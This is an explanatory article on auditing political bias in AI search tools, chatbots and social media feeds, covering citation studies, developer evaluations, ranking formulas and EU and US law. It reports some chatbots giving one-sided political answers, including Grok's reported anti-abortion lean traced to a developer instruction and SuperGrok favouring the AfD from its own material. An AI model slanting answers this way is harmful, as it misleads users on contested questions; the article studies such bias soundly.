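Yang had no measure of what the models could have cited, so comparisons between AI search and ordinary search are useful. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products and to Google and Bing. Using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, they found that the sites cited by each of the eight leaned left on average. Yang also describes a study by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries to Google News and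 to a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool leaned slightly less left than Google News but returned more low-quality material. Much of the lean in AI search therefore probably comes from the search systems and news supply it draws on.

Zhang and colleagues singled out Gemini and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. About 6.4% of the sites Gemini cited were far left. Grok scored worst for neutrality because the bias scores of its sources averaged exactly zero in only 16% of its answers. This test is strange because an answer citing one outlet at −0.5 fails, while an answer citing outlets at −8 and +8 passes. The figure also doesn't show which way Grok leaned. Since 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website, an audit of citations misses most of what Grok's users read.

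An audit's results also depend on the task the model is given. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports that GPT models with web search tended to cite left-leaning outlets with high credibility ratings when checking political claims. But 44% to 59% of their answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had already judged the claim, which is closer to looking up the answer than to choosing among news sources.

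The lean is sometimes to the right. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an Icelandic service and matched 153 of its references to outlets in a national survey. About 57% were to outlets with right-leaning audiences, and none were to RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most popular news source. The references covered only nine outlets, so one or two that were cited often could produce that result.

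### Sources against, summary in favour

An AI-written answer can lean differently from its sources. The clearest example comes from Switzerland, which voted on June 14, 2026, on a proposal by the right-wing Swiss People's Party to cap the population at 10 million. In *Restricted (Over)view*, Hertweck explains how AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich audited Google and Bing during the campaign. A script searched twice a day from Zurich and Bern, using 456 queries in five languages. Supporters called the proposal the "sustainability initiative" and opponents called it the "chaos initiative", so the team searched for both names, alone and with additions such as "pro", "con" and "how to vote?".

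The script ran 192,976 searches and collected 47,728 summaries. Nearly all the usable data came from Google, because Bing went from showing summaries for about 80% of searches to almost none within days. Microsoft had possibly detected the script. Google also kept changing its page layout, which made the script miss citations, but the team recovered them from its saved copies of the full pages.

Seven people read the 638 most-cited pages and labelled which proposal each page concerned and its position on that proposal, rather than scoring outlets from left to right. This was feasible because 78 pages supplied more than half of about 940,000 citations. When two people labelled the same page, they agreed on the proposal 87% of the time, and in those cases they agreed on the page's position 83% of the time.

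More of the cited pages opposed the proposal than supported it, and about a third were balanced, according to Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*. This can't show that Google preferred the opponents without a count of what each side had published. Feinheit, a Zurich advertising agency, examined the text of the answers and concluded that Google's summaries favored the supporters, while ChatGPT and Gemini gave more arguments against. Hertweck told Swissinfo that the summaries usually list arguments for both sides but sometimes explain one side at greater length. Her team has not yet measured this. AlgorithmWatch also has a stake in the subject, since its Berlin office and German media representatives filed a complaint against Google's summaries, but it has published its data for others to check.

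### Political questionnaires

Many reports that chatbots lean left come from a different kind of test, in which researchers give the model a political questionnaire. One such questionnaire is Pew Research Center's 16-question quiz, which places people on a scale from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used such quizzes but called them an imperfect proxy, because they oversimplify political beliefs and cannot capture how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation.

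Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a Washington Post test that asked six models political questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. The Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90% of its answers under the same limit, according to the news digest AInauten (2026), so the limit can't be the whole explanation.

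In the Post's test, Google's model was the most balanced and OpenAI's leaned furthest left, whereas in Yang's citation data, Google's models cited the largest share of left-leaning outlets and OpenAI's the smallest. The tests used different models about a year apart, but a single model could produce both results, because a questionnaire measures the position a model takes when pressed for one, while citations depend on what the search software retrieves. A model can write a neutral summary of a left-leaning newspaper's report, or argue for higher taxes on the rich while citing only Reuters. To find out how closely a model's citations and positions are related, an auditor would have to score both the sources and the text of the same answers.

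Researchers can also ask readers whether answers seem slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-wing slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Agreement between the parties makes this perception harder to dismiss as partisan, though an accurate answer can also seem slanted if the facts are unwelcome.

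### Accusations from the right and the left

*The Algorithmic Tilt* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearPolitics, makes the general conservative complaint that models learn from news outlets, universities and encyclopedias that share a progressive outlook, and so repeat that outlook without anyone planning it. The piece offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible and most American tests find a lean to the left. Critics quoted by Fox News go further and accuse chatbots of silencing opposing views. They have some support, since the citations include almost no right-leaning outlets, but Gemini's answers in the Post's test show that a model can routinely present conservative arguments.

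The main fear on the left is that owners or governments will push models to the right. President Trump signed an order requiring AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and Schaul reports that Democrats feared it would tilt them rightwards. The best evidence for this fear concerns Grok. In *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, Fratzscher (2026) asked five chatbots to assess possible future governments of Germany and the state of Saxony-Anhalt. SuperGrok, the paid version of Grok, rated the radical-right AfD as the most effective choice on nearly half of the economic and social indicators, and relied mostly on the AfD's own material. The other four chatbots gave very different assessments. Fratzscher suspects deliberate distortion, which the answers alone can't prove. According to Swissinfo, researchers at Oxford and Potsdam found that Grok leaned against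 abortion and traced this to an instruction from its developers.

Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* raises another concern from the left. In a study of more than 150 websites, far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible to the programs that collect text for AI companies, while centre-left outlets were less than 40% accessible because many block these programs. This could affect what future models learn, but in Yang's data from spring 2025, right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2% of news citations in AI search.

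### The developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, during what Fortune (2025) called the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five faults:

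- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare on neutral prompts and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. That last result is hard to interpret because the liberal and conservative prompts are not exact counterparts. One liberal prompt mentions "racist border militarization" and dying children, while the conservative version calls for using the military against an invasion. Differences in how forceful the wording is, rather than the model, may explain the result.

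OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 concerned a political dispute, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of those answers were biased. The test also excluded web search, so it doesn't cover how ChatGPT chooses sources.

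Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, a method closer to the matched résumés of discrimination research. The model receives the same request from opposing positions, such as an essay for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two answers are equally detailed, engaged and well supported, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. Anthropic had reported manual versions of this assessment with its models since February 2025.

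| Model | Even-handedness | Ran with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can appreciably change the result. The comparison is therefore unfair to GPT-5 as a model, and it doesn't reproduce what ChatGPT's users see.

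Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness. When Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Two language models can agree and still be wrong if they share a political lean, which can also happen when they label news articles. The graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

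Critics objected to OpenAI's standards. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, argued that OpenAI's paper was about something other than objectivity, its stated subject. Several of the five faults it measures do concern the model's manner more than the accuracy of its answers. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the Media Research Center, disputed the finding that bias mostly follows charged prompts. It said it had drawn biased answers with neutral questions, including one that asked for a one-word answer on whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown. That question is calmly worded, but a one-word answer to it cannot be balanced. It tests whether the model will take a side on demand, which is worth knowing but differs from what OpenAI measured.

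Anthropic's standard rewards equally strong evidence for both positions, so in factual disputes where the evidence favours one side, a model that represents the evidence accurately may lose marks. Neither company's headline score shows which side the failed answers favoured.

Each company chose the standard by which it judged its own products, but this objection applies less to Anthropic. OpenAI compared only its own models, while Anthropic also tested competitors and reported that two of them scored slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test with other graders or settings. It also concedes that no agreed definition of political bias exists and that other measures might give quite different results. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says the company has held feedback sessions with groups from across the political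 spectrum, but such sessions give those groups less control over the test than writing the prompts or grading the answers would.

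## Finding the cause of a skew

A skew can have several causes, which call for different responses. Google might show mostly left-leaning news because left-leaning outlets publish more of it, or because an engineer lowered the other side's scores. The complaint is about publishing in the first case and about Google in the second. Damião and colleagues note that earlier search audits rarely separated the effects of a ranking's own criteria from those of circumstances such as the popularity of outlets.

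### Six causes and their tests

| Possible cause | Test | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal supply | Compare the results with everything published on the same subject | The skew disappears against supply |
| Unequal demand | Swap left-leaning and right-leaning items at random | One side gets more clicks from the same position |
| Search optimisation by publishers | Track a site that changes its page code but not its articles | Its articles move up or down |
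| Ranking by engagement | Rank the same posts again without likes, replies and viewing time | The skew shrinks |
| Quality rules | Compare equally reliable outlets on each side | They do equally well |
| Deliberate adjustment by the owner | Look for a sudden change that helps one side only in the ranked feed, then for code or documents behind it | Nothing else explains the change, or a record of the decision exists |

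These causes can combine. An owner might choose to rank by engagement because it helps one side, so finding an ordinary mechanism doesn't prove that nobody intended the result. A failed test can also rule out only part of a cause. For example, none of the engagement models that Ibrahim's team built for TikTok reproduced its skew, but the team had no data on viewing time.

Supply is usually the easiest cause to check. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often politicians posted with how often they appeared in the For You feed. The Greens wrote 23.3% of politicians' posts but made up only 5.2% of appearances, while the centre-right CDU wrote 13.5% and made up 9.9%. The far-right AfD appeared most often. The number of posts can't explain why the Greens appeared so rarely. The paper suggests that AfD posts may have attracted more likes and reposts,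 but that hypothesis needs its own test.

### Clicks and rankings

Demand is harder to measure, because clicks depend partly on the ranking and the ranking may depend on clicks. In 2024, Google confirmed that leaked internal documents were genuine. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, cite them as a sign that Google takes engagement into account.

Suppose two articles are equally appealing, but 30% of users click on whichever comes first and 15% on whichever comes second. The software happens to put article A first. After 1,000 searches, A has 300 clicks and B has 150. If the software ranks by clicks, it will keep A first, and after another 1,000 searches A will lead by 600 clicks to 300. An auditor with only the click totals would conclude that users prefer A by two to one.

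Dividing by the clicks that each position normally gets removes the illusion:

appeal = clicks / (times shown × usual click rate for that position)

Both articles score 1. But the usual click rates come from earlier rankings, in which the first result was often also better, so they reflect quality as well as position. Swapping the order at random avoids this problem because each article then appears equally often in each position.

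Even this experiment measures only what users prefer now. An outlet that has ranked highly for ten years has probably gained loyal readers and links from other sites, so it may win a fair test because its past ranking was unfairly high.

### A few outlets across many searches

Hernandes and Corsi wanted to know which outlets Google favours and why. They took search terms from Google's lists of trending searches in Brazil, the UK and the US, so about half concerned sport. From March 11 to April 1, 2024, their software searched for each term five times, three hours apart, and saved the results from Google's News tab. It collected 143,976 results from 4,296 outlets for 2,298 terms.

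They measured how concentrated the results were in three ways:

CRₖ = combined share of the k largest outlets

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Gini = Σ (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

Here s is an outlet's share of the results and x is its number of results, with the n outlets numbered from smallest to largest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 1 if one outlet has all the results and approaches zero if the results are spread thinly over many outlets. The Gini coefficient is zero if all outlets have equal shares and approaches 1 if a few have nearly all the results.

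Suppose ten searches each return ten articles from ten different outlets. The same five outlets appear in all ten searches, and each of the other outlets appears only once.

| | One page | All ten pages |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets | 10 | 55 |
| Share of the five largest | 50% | 50% |
| HHI | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Gini | 0 | 0.41 |

Each page looks perfectly balanced, but someone who runs all ten searches keeps seeing the same five outlets. The Gini coefficient detects this concentration, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) falls because the 50 small outlets reduce the large outlets' shares.

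Google's results had the same pattern. For a single search, the HHI averaged 0.09 and the Gini coefficient 0.32. Across all searches, the HHI was 0.005 and the Gini coefficient 0.82. About 90 outlets, 2.1% of the total, supplied half the results. The ten largest supplied 36% of the results in the UK, 29% in Brazil and 21% in the US. A second round of 77,887 results gave similar figures.

Hernandes and Corsi also weighted results by position and reported that ten outlets then had between 77% and 81% of the total in each country. These figures are doubtful because they imply that all ten outlets had almost identical shares of about 8%, which is hard to reconcile with the reported HHI of 0.011.

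More popular outlets tended to appear more often, with popularity measured by Open PageRank, a score based on links between websites. Each extra point was associated with 14 more results, but popularity explained only 7% of the variation in how often outlets appeared. The score imitates PageRank, which Google uses, so it cannot separate readers' preferences from Google's. In Brazil, Correio Braziliense appeared more often than Folha de S.Paulo, the country's largest newspaper, despite having only 2% as many subscribers.

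The leading British and American outlets also had better reliability ratings, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for popularity. In the UK, the Daily Mail (reliability score 0.38) had the second-highest number of results, ahead of The Guardian (0.75), an order that a strict quality rule would not produce.

Google's British and American results leaned further left than the articles for the same search terms in Media Cloud, a news archive, so the supply of articles does not seem to explain the whole skew. After adjusting for popularity, Hernandes and Corsi found no significant link between an outlet's lean and its number of results, but right-leaning outlets in the US still ranked lower on the page. This evidence fits a preference for popular outlets that happen to lean left, plus some effect on order that popularity doesn't explain. Only 41% of the British and American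 outlets had a lean rating, though those outlets supplied 72% of the results.

Google also favoured new articles. Those in first place were 13.3 hours old on average, compared with 17.2 hours for those in sixth place or lower. Each extra article an outlet published about a subject raised its odds of appearing by about 10%. This gives publishers a reason to produce many quick updates, and it favours whichever side has more staff to write them.

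Publishers can also influence their ranking in less visible ways. Brazilian news sites republish BBC Brasil articles with a tag in the page code that identifies the BBC's version as the original. Google may then credit the BBC with the readers of every copy. The BBC was the only outlet that ranked among the leaders in all three countries, but Hernandes and Corsi do not claim that the tag is the reason. Comparing republished articles with and without the tag could test whether it is.

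### Replies and the partisan gap on X

Social feeds depend even more on users' reactions. Epstein and colleagues examined what this does on X, using the feeds they recorded from 715 American users in autumn 2024. A language model labelled the posts for 19 values, such as caring and tradition. The researchers then estimated how each value affected a post's chance of moving from the accounts a user followed into the For You feed. Finally, they compared the order of the values that the ranking favoured with the order each user gave in a questionnaire:

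ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a value's places in the two orders, and n is the number of values. ρ is +1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. If someone ranks caring first, then nature, tradition and security, and the feed favours security most, then caring, tradition and nature, the differences are 1, 2, 0 and 3, and ρ is −0.4.

People's values fairly closely matched the posts from accounts they followed, with an average correlation of +0.302 and no difference between the parties. So the partisan gap did not come from who they followed.

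| Average correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the ranking favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| What users reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| What users liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| What users replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The last row suggests an explanation. People often reply to argue, and Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In this invented example, the score is the chance of a like plus 27 times the chance of a reply.

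| User and post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, agreeable post | 10% | 0.5% | 0.235 |
| Democrat, provocative post | 1% | 3% | 0.82 |
| Republican, agreeable post | 10% | 3% | 0.91 |
| Republican, provocative post | 1% | 0.5% | 0.145 |

A single formula, with no reference to party, puts the provocative post first for the Democrat and the agreeable post first for the Republican. If the Democrat replies again, the software will predict more replies of that kind and show more provocative posts. In Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, says that platforms mistake angry engagement for a desire to see more.

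The evidence for this mechanism is thin. About 65 of the 961 recorded reactions (6.8%) were replies, and Epstein and colleagues say others still need to test the causal claim. Ziv Epstein told Gault that X might simply have more right-wing content.

The ranking favoured tradition, security and obedience to rules, and disfavoured caring. The researchers seem to have compared every user with this one list of favoured values. If so, another possible explanation for the gap is simply that the list is closer to what Republicans value. A deliberate conservative tilt could produce the same gap.

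Changing the ranking is a better test. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reordered Twitter posts by what users said they wanted to see, which reduced angry and partisan content. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in August 2026 that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts far more weight in its ranking, and that this cut "ragebait" roughly tenfold. If replies caused the partisan gap, the gap should have narrowed since then, which a repeat of the study could check.

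### The jump in Elon Musk's reach

Musk endorsed Trump on July 13, 2024, shortly after the attempt to assassinate Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) investigated whether X then started boosting Musk's posts. They compared the engagement on Musk's posts from January 1 to October 25 with that of other prominent political accounts, including Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders and Tucker Carlson.

They used a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to find when the figures changed:

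Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − average)

Suppose an account gets 4, 5, 3, 4, 9, 10, 8 and 9 million views on eight successive days, an average of 6.5 million. S, the running total of each day's difference from that average, falls to −10 million on the fourth day and then climbs back to zero. This turning point dates the change to the end of the fourth day. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports that the turning point for Musk's account coincided with his endorsement of Donald Trump.

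The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences to subtract whatever had happened to everyone:

extra change = (Musk after − Musk before) − (others after − others before)

By this measure, Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million extra views each. But subtracting view counts, rather than taking their ratio, exaggerates the effect for a large account. If views doubled for everyone, an account that started with 10 million would gain 9 million more than one that started with 1 million, even though neither got special treatment.

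| Increase after mid-July | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 138% | 57% | 1.52 times |
| Reposts | 238% | 152% | 1.34 times |
| Likes | 186% | 130% | 1.24 times |

Musk gained more than the others, but the comparison is valid only if his figures would have followed theirs without a boost from X. Unlike them, he owned X and endorsed a presidential candidate on the day someone shot at that candidate. News coverage alone could have brought him more readers. His lead over the other accounts was larger in views than in likes, which could have happened because X pushed his posts to less interested people or because curious newcomers came to read them.

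A boost for Musk's account could spread Republican messages without being a rule that favours Republicans. He reportedly had about 80 engineers raise the reach of his own posts in 2023, after a Super Bowl post by President Biden outperformed his. That makes another boost plausible, but he was concerned then about his own popularity.

Graham and Andrejevic looked for a partisan effect by comparing five popular accounts from each party. Republican accounts gained more views after mid-July, but they were already ahead, and the parties did not differ significantly in reposts. Their abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, describes a shift that affected all the accounts examined. X had restricted researchers' access to data, so some posts may be missing. Graham and Andrejevic concede that outsiders cannot be certain whether X changed its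 ranking.

An auditor would need the ranked and chronological feeds of the same users, from before and after the change, to tell whether the platform boosted posts or the public was more interested in them. A boost to Musk's account should raise his posts about rockets as well as those about Trump, and place them above other people's posts with similar engagement. A rule favoring Republicans should raise many Republican accounts at once, including small ones that were not in the news.

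### What X's published code can settle

An explicit rule would be easiest to find in the code. Twitter published part of its code in 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted but apparently authentic. The code included labels for whether a tweet's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used the labels only to track how changes affected each group, and it soon deleted them.

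X's current system, whose code was released in January 2026, uses a model based on Grok to predict how each user will react to a post. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argues that any lean is now in the trained model instead of in rules people can read. If right-wing posts provoke more reactions, the model can favour them even if nobody instructed it to.

X published much more on August 13, including its filters and the weights it gives each predicted reaction, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X combined about 60 predictions to score each post. A like had a weight of 0.5, and a reply had a weight of 5. For original posts by people who follow each other, the reply weight rose to 20.

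With these weights, an auditor can calculate the effect of a change to the formula. For the Democrat in the earlier example, the provocative post still scores higher than the agreeable one, 0.155 to 0.075. If the agreeable post comes from a friend, its score doubles to 0.15 and the two are almost equal.

The code can also reveal explicit political rules. The August version had a filter that removed certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law. A similar rule against one American party would be visible if it were in the published files.

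But *What's missing* (2026) reports that the files leave out the live model's trained weights and the prompts for the Grok-based system that labels posts. So the published formula can't show whether the live model predicts more replies to right-wing posts, or whether the labels fall more heavily on one side. It also can't prove that X runs the same code. TechNews reported that Musk promised in July 2026 to let outside reviewers check this.

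The system changes quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in the newest release, from early December. X now labels posts that fish for replies and says it ignores predicted replies when ranking them. Mick could not confirm that this rule was active, because the public code lacked one switch. These releases are not enough to establish what X did in 2024, when Epstein's group recorded its feeds and Musk's reach jumped.

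Auditors could test the labels without the missing prompts. X now lets users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file listing the labels on their account and posts. Researchers could collect these files from volunteers on the left and right, then have a politically balanced panel judge the posts without seeing the labels. If X labelled one side's posts more often than posts from the other side that the panel judged equally manipulative, that would be evidence of unequal treatment, but it wouldn't show who, if anyone, intended it.

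## Access to data, the law and remedies

To find the cause of a partisan bias, auditors need some data that only the companies hold, such as how long TikTok's users watch each video. European Union law gives some researchers a right to part of this data and requires the largest services to assess their own effect on elections. The United States has no such federal law, and its Constitution largely protects a company's choice of what to rank first.

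### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, which supervises these services, lists Google Search, Bing, YouTube, TikTok and X among them, but not Apple News. It added ChatGPT as a search engine on August 31, 2026, and the duties take effect for a service four months after the Commission lists it.

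Every year, these companies must assess the risks their services create, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then reduce those risks, for example by changing how they recommend content. The DSA does not set each party's share of a feed, so a skewed feed is not illegal in itself. But an audit that finds a large skew can help regulators identify a risk the company failed to assess or reduce. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

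The companies must also pay an outside firm to audit their compliance every year. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, say that these auditors have mostly checked procedures. They add that X received the only critical report in the first round and then changed auditors.

Every recommendation system on these services must also have an option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed is one way to comply. TikTok instead offers a feed of videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so the feed will reflect any partisan lean among popular videos.

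### What researchers can obtain

Under the DSA, researchers apply to the company itself for public data. For internal data they need approval from a national regulator, under rules that the Commission adopted in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. An approved researcher could ask for the viewing times that Ibrahim's team lacked. But the research must concern risks in the EU, so a study of an American election would be unlikely to qualify.

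Companies mostly supply public data through research interfaces, which let approved researchers query a database. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete these databases are. They ran one simulated account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved more than 4,000 recommended posts, then searched for them through the official interfaces.

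| What was missing | Amount |
|---|---|
| Instagram posts from accounts with too few followers | 49% of the posts shown |
| TikTok posts that became unavailable within weeks | 18% to 23%, and about twice that for political posts |
| Data fields for each TikTok post | 154 of 186 |
| Data fields for each Instagram post | 136 of 236 |

The exact percentages come from only two accounts and may not apply to other users. The missing fields matter most for finding a cause, because they include labels showing whether the company had moderated a post or lowered its ranking.

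Missing posts can also create a false skew. Suppose a feed shows 500 left-wing and 500 right-wing posts, and the company later removes 5% of the left-wing posts and 20% of the right-wing ones. Those are roughly the rates at which Twitter suspended the two groups of hashtag users after the 2020 election. The database would then hold 475 left-wing and 400 right-wing posts. An auditor who relied on it would report that 54% of the feed was left-wing, although users saw an even split.

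Official access also gives the company some control over the research. TikTok can monitor everything non-academic researchers do in the computing environment it provides, and its staff check larger queries before releasing the results, according to *TikTok's Research API* (2025). Some companies require researchers to submit drafts before publication.

Researchers can now go to court if a company refuses them data. On February 17, 2026, Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, access to public data for a study of the Hungarian election. The court rejected X's arguments that only individuals count as researchers and that the group was an activist organisation. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, who work for the winning side, stress in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026) that researchers can sue where they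 are based instead of in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. The ruling does not bind other German courts, though, and the group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue.

### The Commission's cases against X and TikTok

These are the cases that bear most directly on political audits, as they stood in early November 2026.

| Company | Subject | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| X | Researchers' access to public data | Fine in December 2025, action plan accepted in July 2026 |
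| X | Risks from its recommendation system | Investigation extended in January 2026, no findings yet |
| TikTok | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary finding of a breach in October 2025 |
| TikTok | Risks to elections | Open since December 2024 |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding of a breach on November 6, 2026 |

The Commission fined X €120 million, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. It found that X had accepted only 4.7% of their requests. The decision also established that a company cannot use high prices to keep researchers out or use its contracts to ban them from scraping (collecting public pages with software), as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains.

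In its action plan, X promised free access, faster reviews and new terms on scraping. The European Commission accepted the plan, which the board of national regulators had judged insufficient, and gave the company six months to deliver, followed by an outside audit (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, so its database could have the same gaps as TikTok's and Instagram's. They suggest that the outside auditor compare the database with what users see.

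The investigation of X's recommendations now includes X's switch to a system based on Grok, according to IT-Online. This case is the most likely to address the questions that X's published code leaves open.

The TikTok election case began after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election, which the independent candidate Călin Georgescu had won. Romanian authorities had sent the Commission classified documents about disinformation campaigns that bots had allegedly amplified. The Commission is examining whether TikTok did enough to stop outsiders from manipulating its recommendations, and how it handled political advertising, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*. According to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026), a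 Commission spokesman described the investigation as ongoing in October 2026 and said evidence from other elections could contribute to it. The DSA sets no deadline for completing such investigations.

The November finding on rabbit holes concerns repeated videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. TikTok called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission has so far made no finding on whether either company's feed favours the left or the right.

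### Why American law protects ranking

In 2021, Florida and Texas tried to regulate political bias directly by passing laws that limited how large social networks could remove or demote posts. The Texas law banned discrimination by viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's main feed and YouTube's home page. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. A state cannot override those choices just because it wants a better balance of views. A law requiring equal space for left and right in such a feed would therefore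 almost certainly fail, even if it were based on a good audit.

Lower courts have protected search results too. In 2014, a federal court in New York dismissed a suit by pro-democracy activists who said that the Chinese search engine Baidu had hidden their writing from American users.

The Supreme Court majority did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the company's own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company expresses anything when its software simply shows people what they seem to like. Three other justices considered the majority's discussion of feeds non-binding. The court also did not decide how much a state can make companies disclose about their moderation.

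The cause of a skew may therefore matter in court. A company that deliberately demoted one party's posts could defend this as its own expression, and might have a stronger defence than a company whose software favoured a party only because that party's posts attracted more replies.

### The Federal Trade Commission's letter to Apple

Apple's editors pick its top stories by hand, so their choices closely resemble a newspaper's. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), instead relied on consumer protection law when he wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, on February 11, 2026. He sent the letter after President Trump shared a New York Post report on the Media Research Center's count of Apple News stories.

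Ferguson conceded that the FTC is not the "speech police" and cannot require Apple to select news to suit an ideology. But he argued that the First Amendment does not protect "material misrepresentations made to consumers", Fox News reported. The FTC lists three grounds on which favouring one viewpoint might break the law, and each would need different evidence.

| Possible ground | Evidence it would need |
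|---|---|
| It contradicts the company's terms of service | A specific promise that the company broke |
| It contradicts what consumers reasonably expect, and the company hides it | A survey of how users think the stories are chosen |
| It causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs | Proof of harm to people who could open another news app |

Ferguson cited the Post's article and a report by the Media Research Center, according to the advertising lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Both relied on the center's own counts, which found no stories from right-leaning outlets among January's 620 top stories. A count can reveal a skew, but it can't by itself establish any of the three grounds. Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News* (2026) noted that Ferguson also didn't name a specific term that Apple had broken.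 Apple's description of the app doesn't promise political balance.

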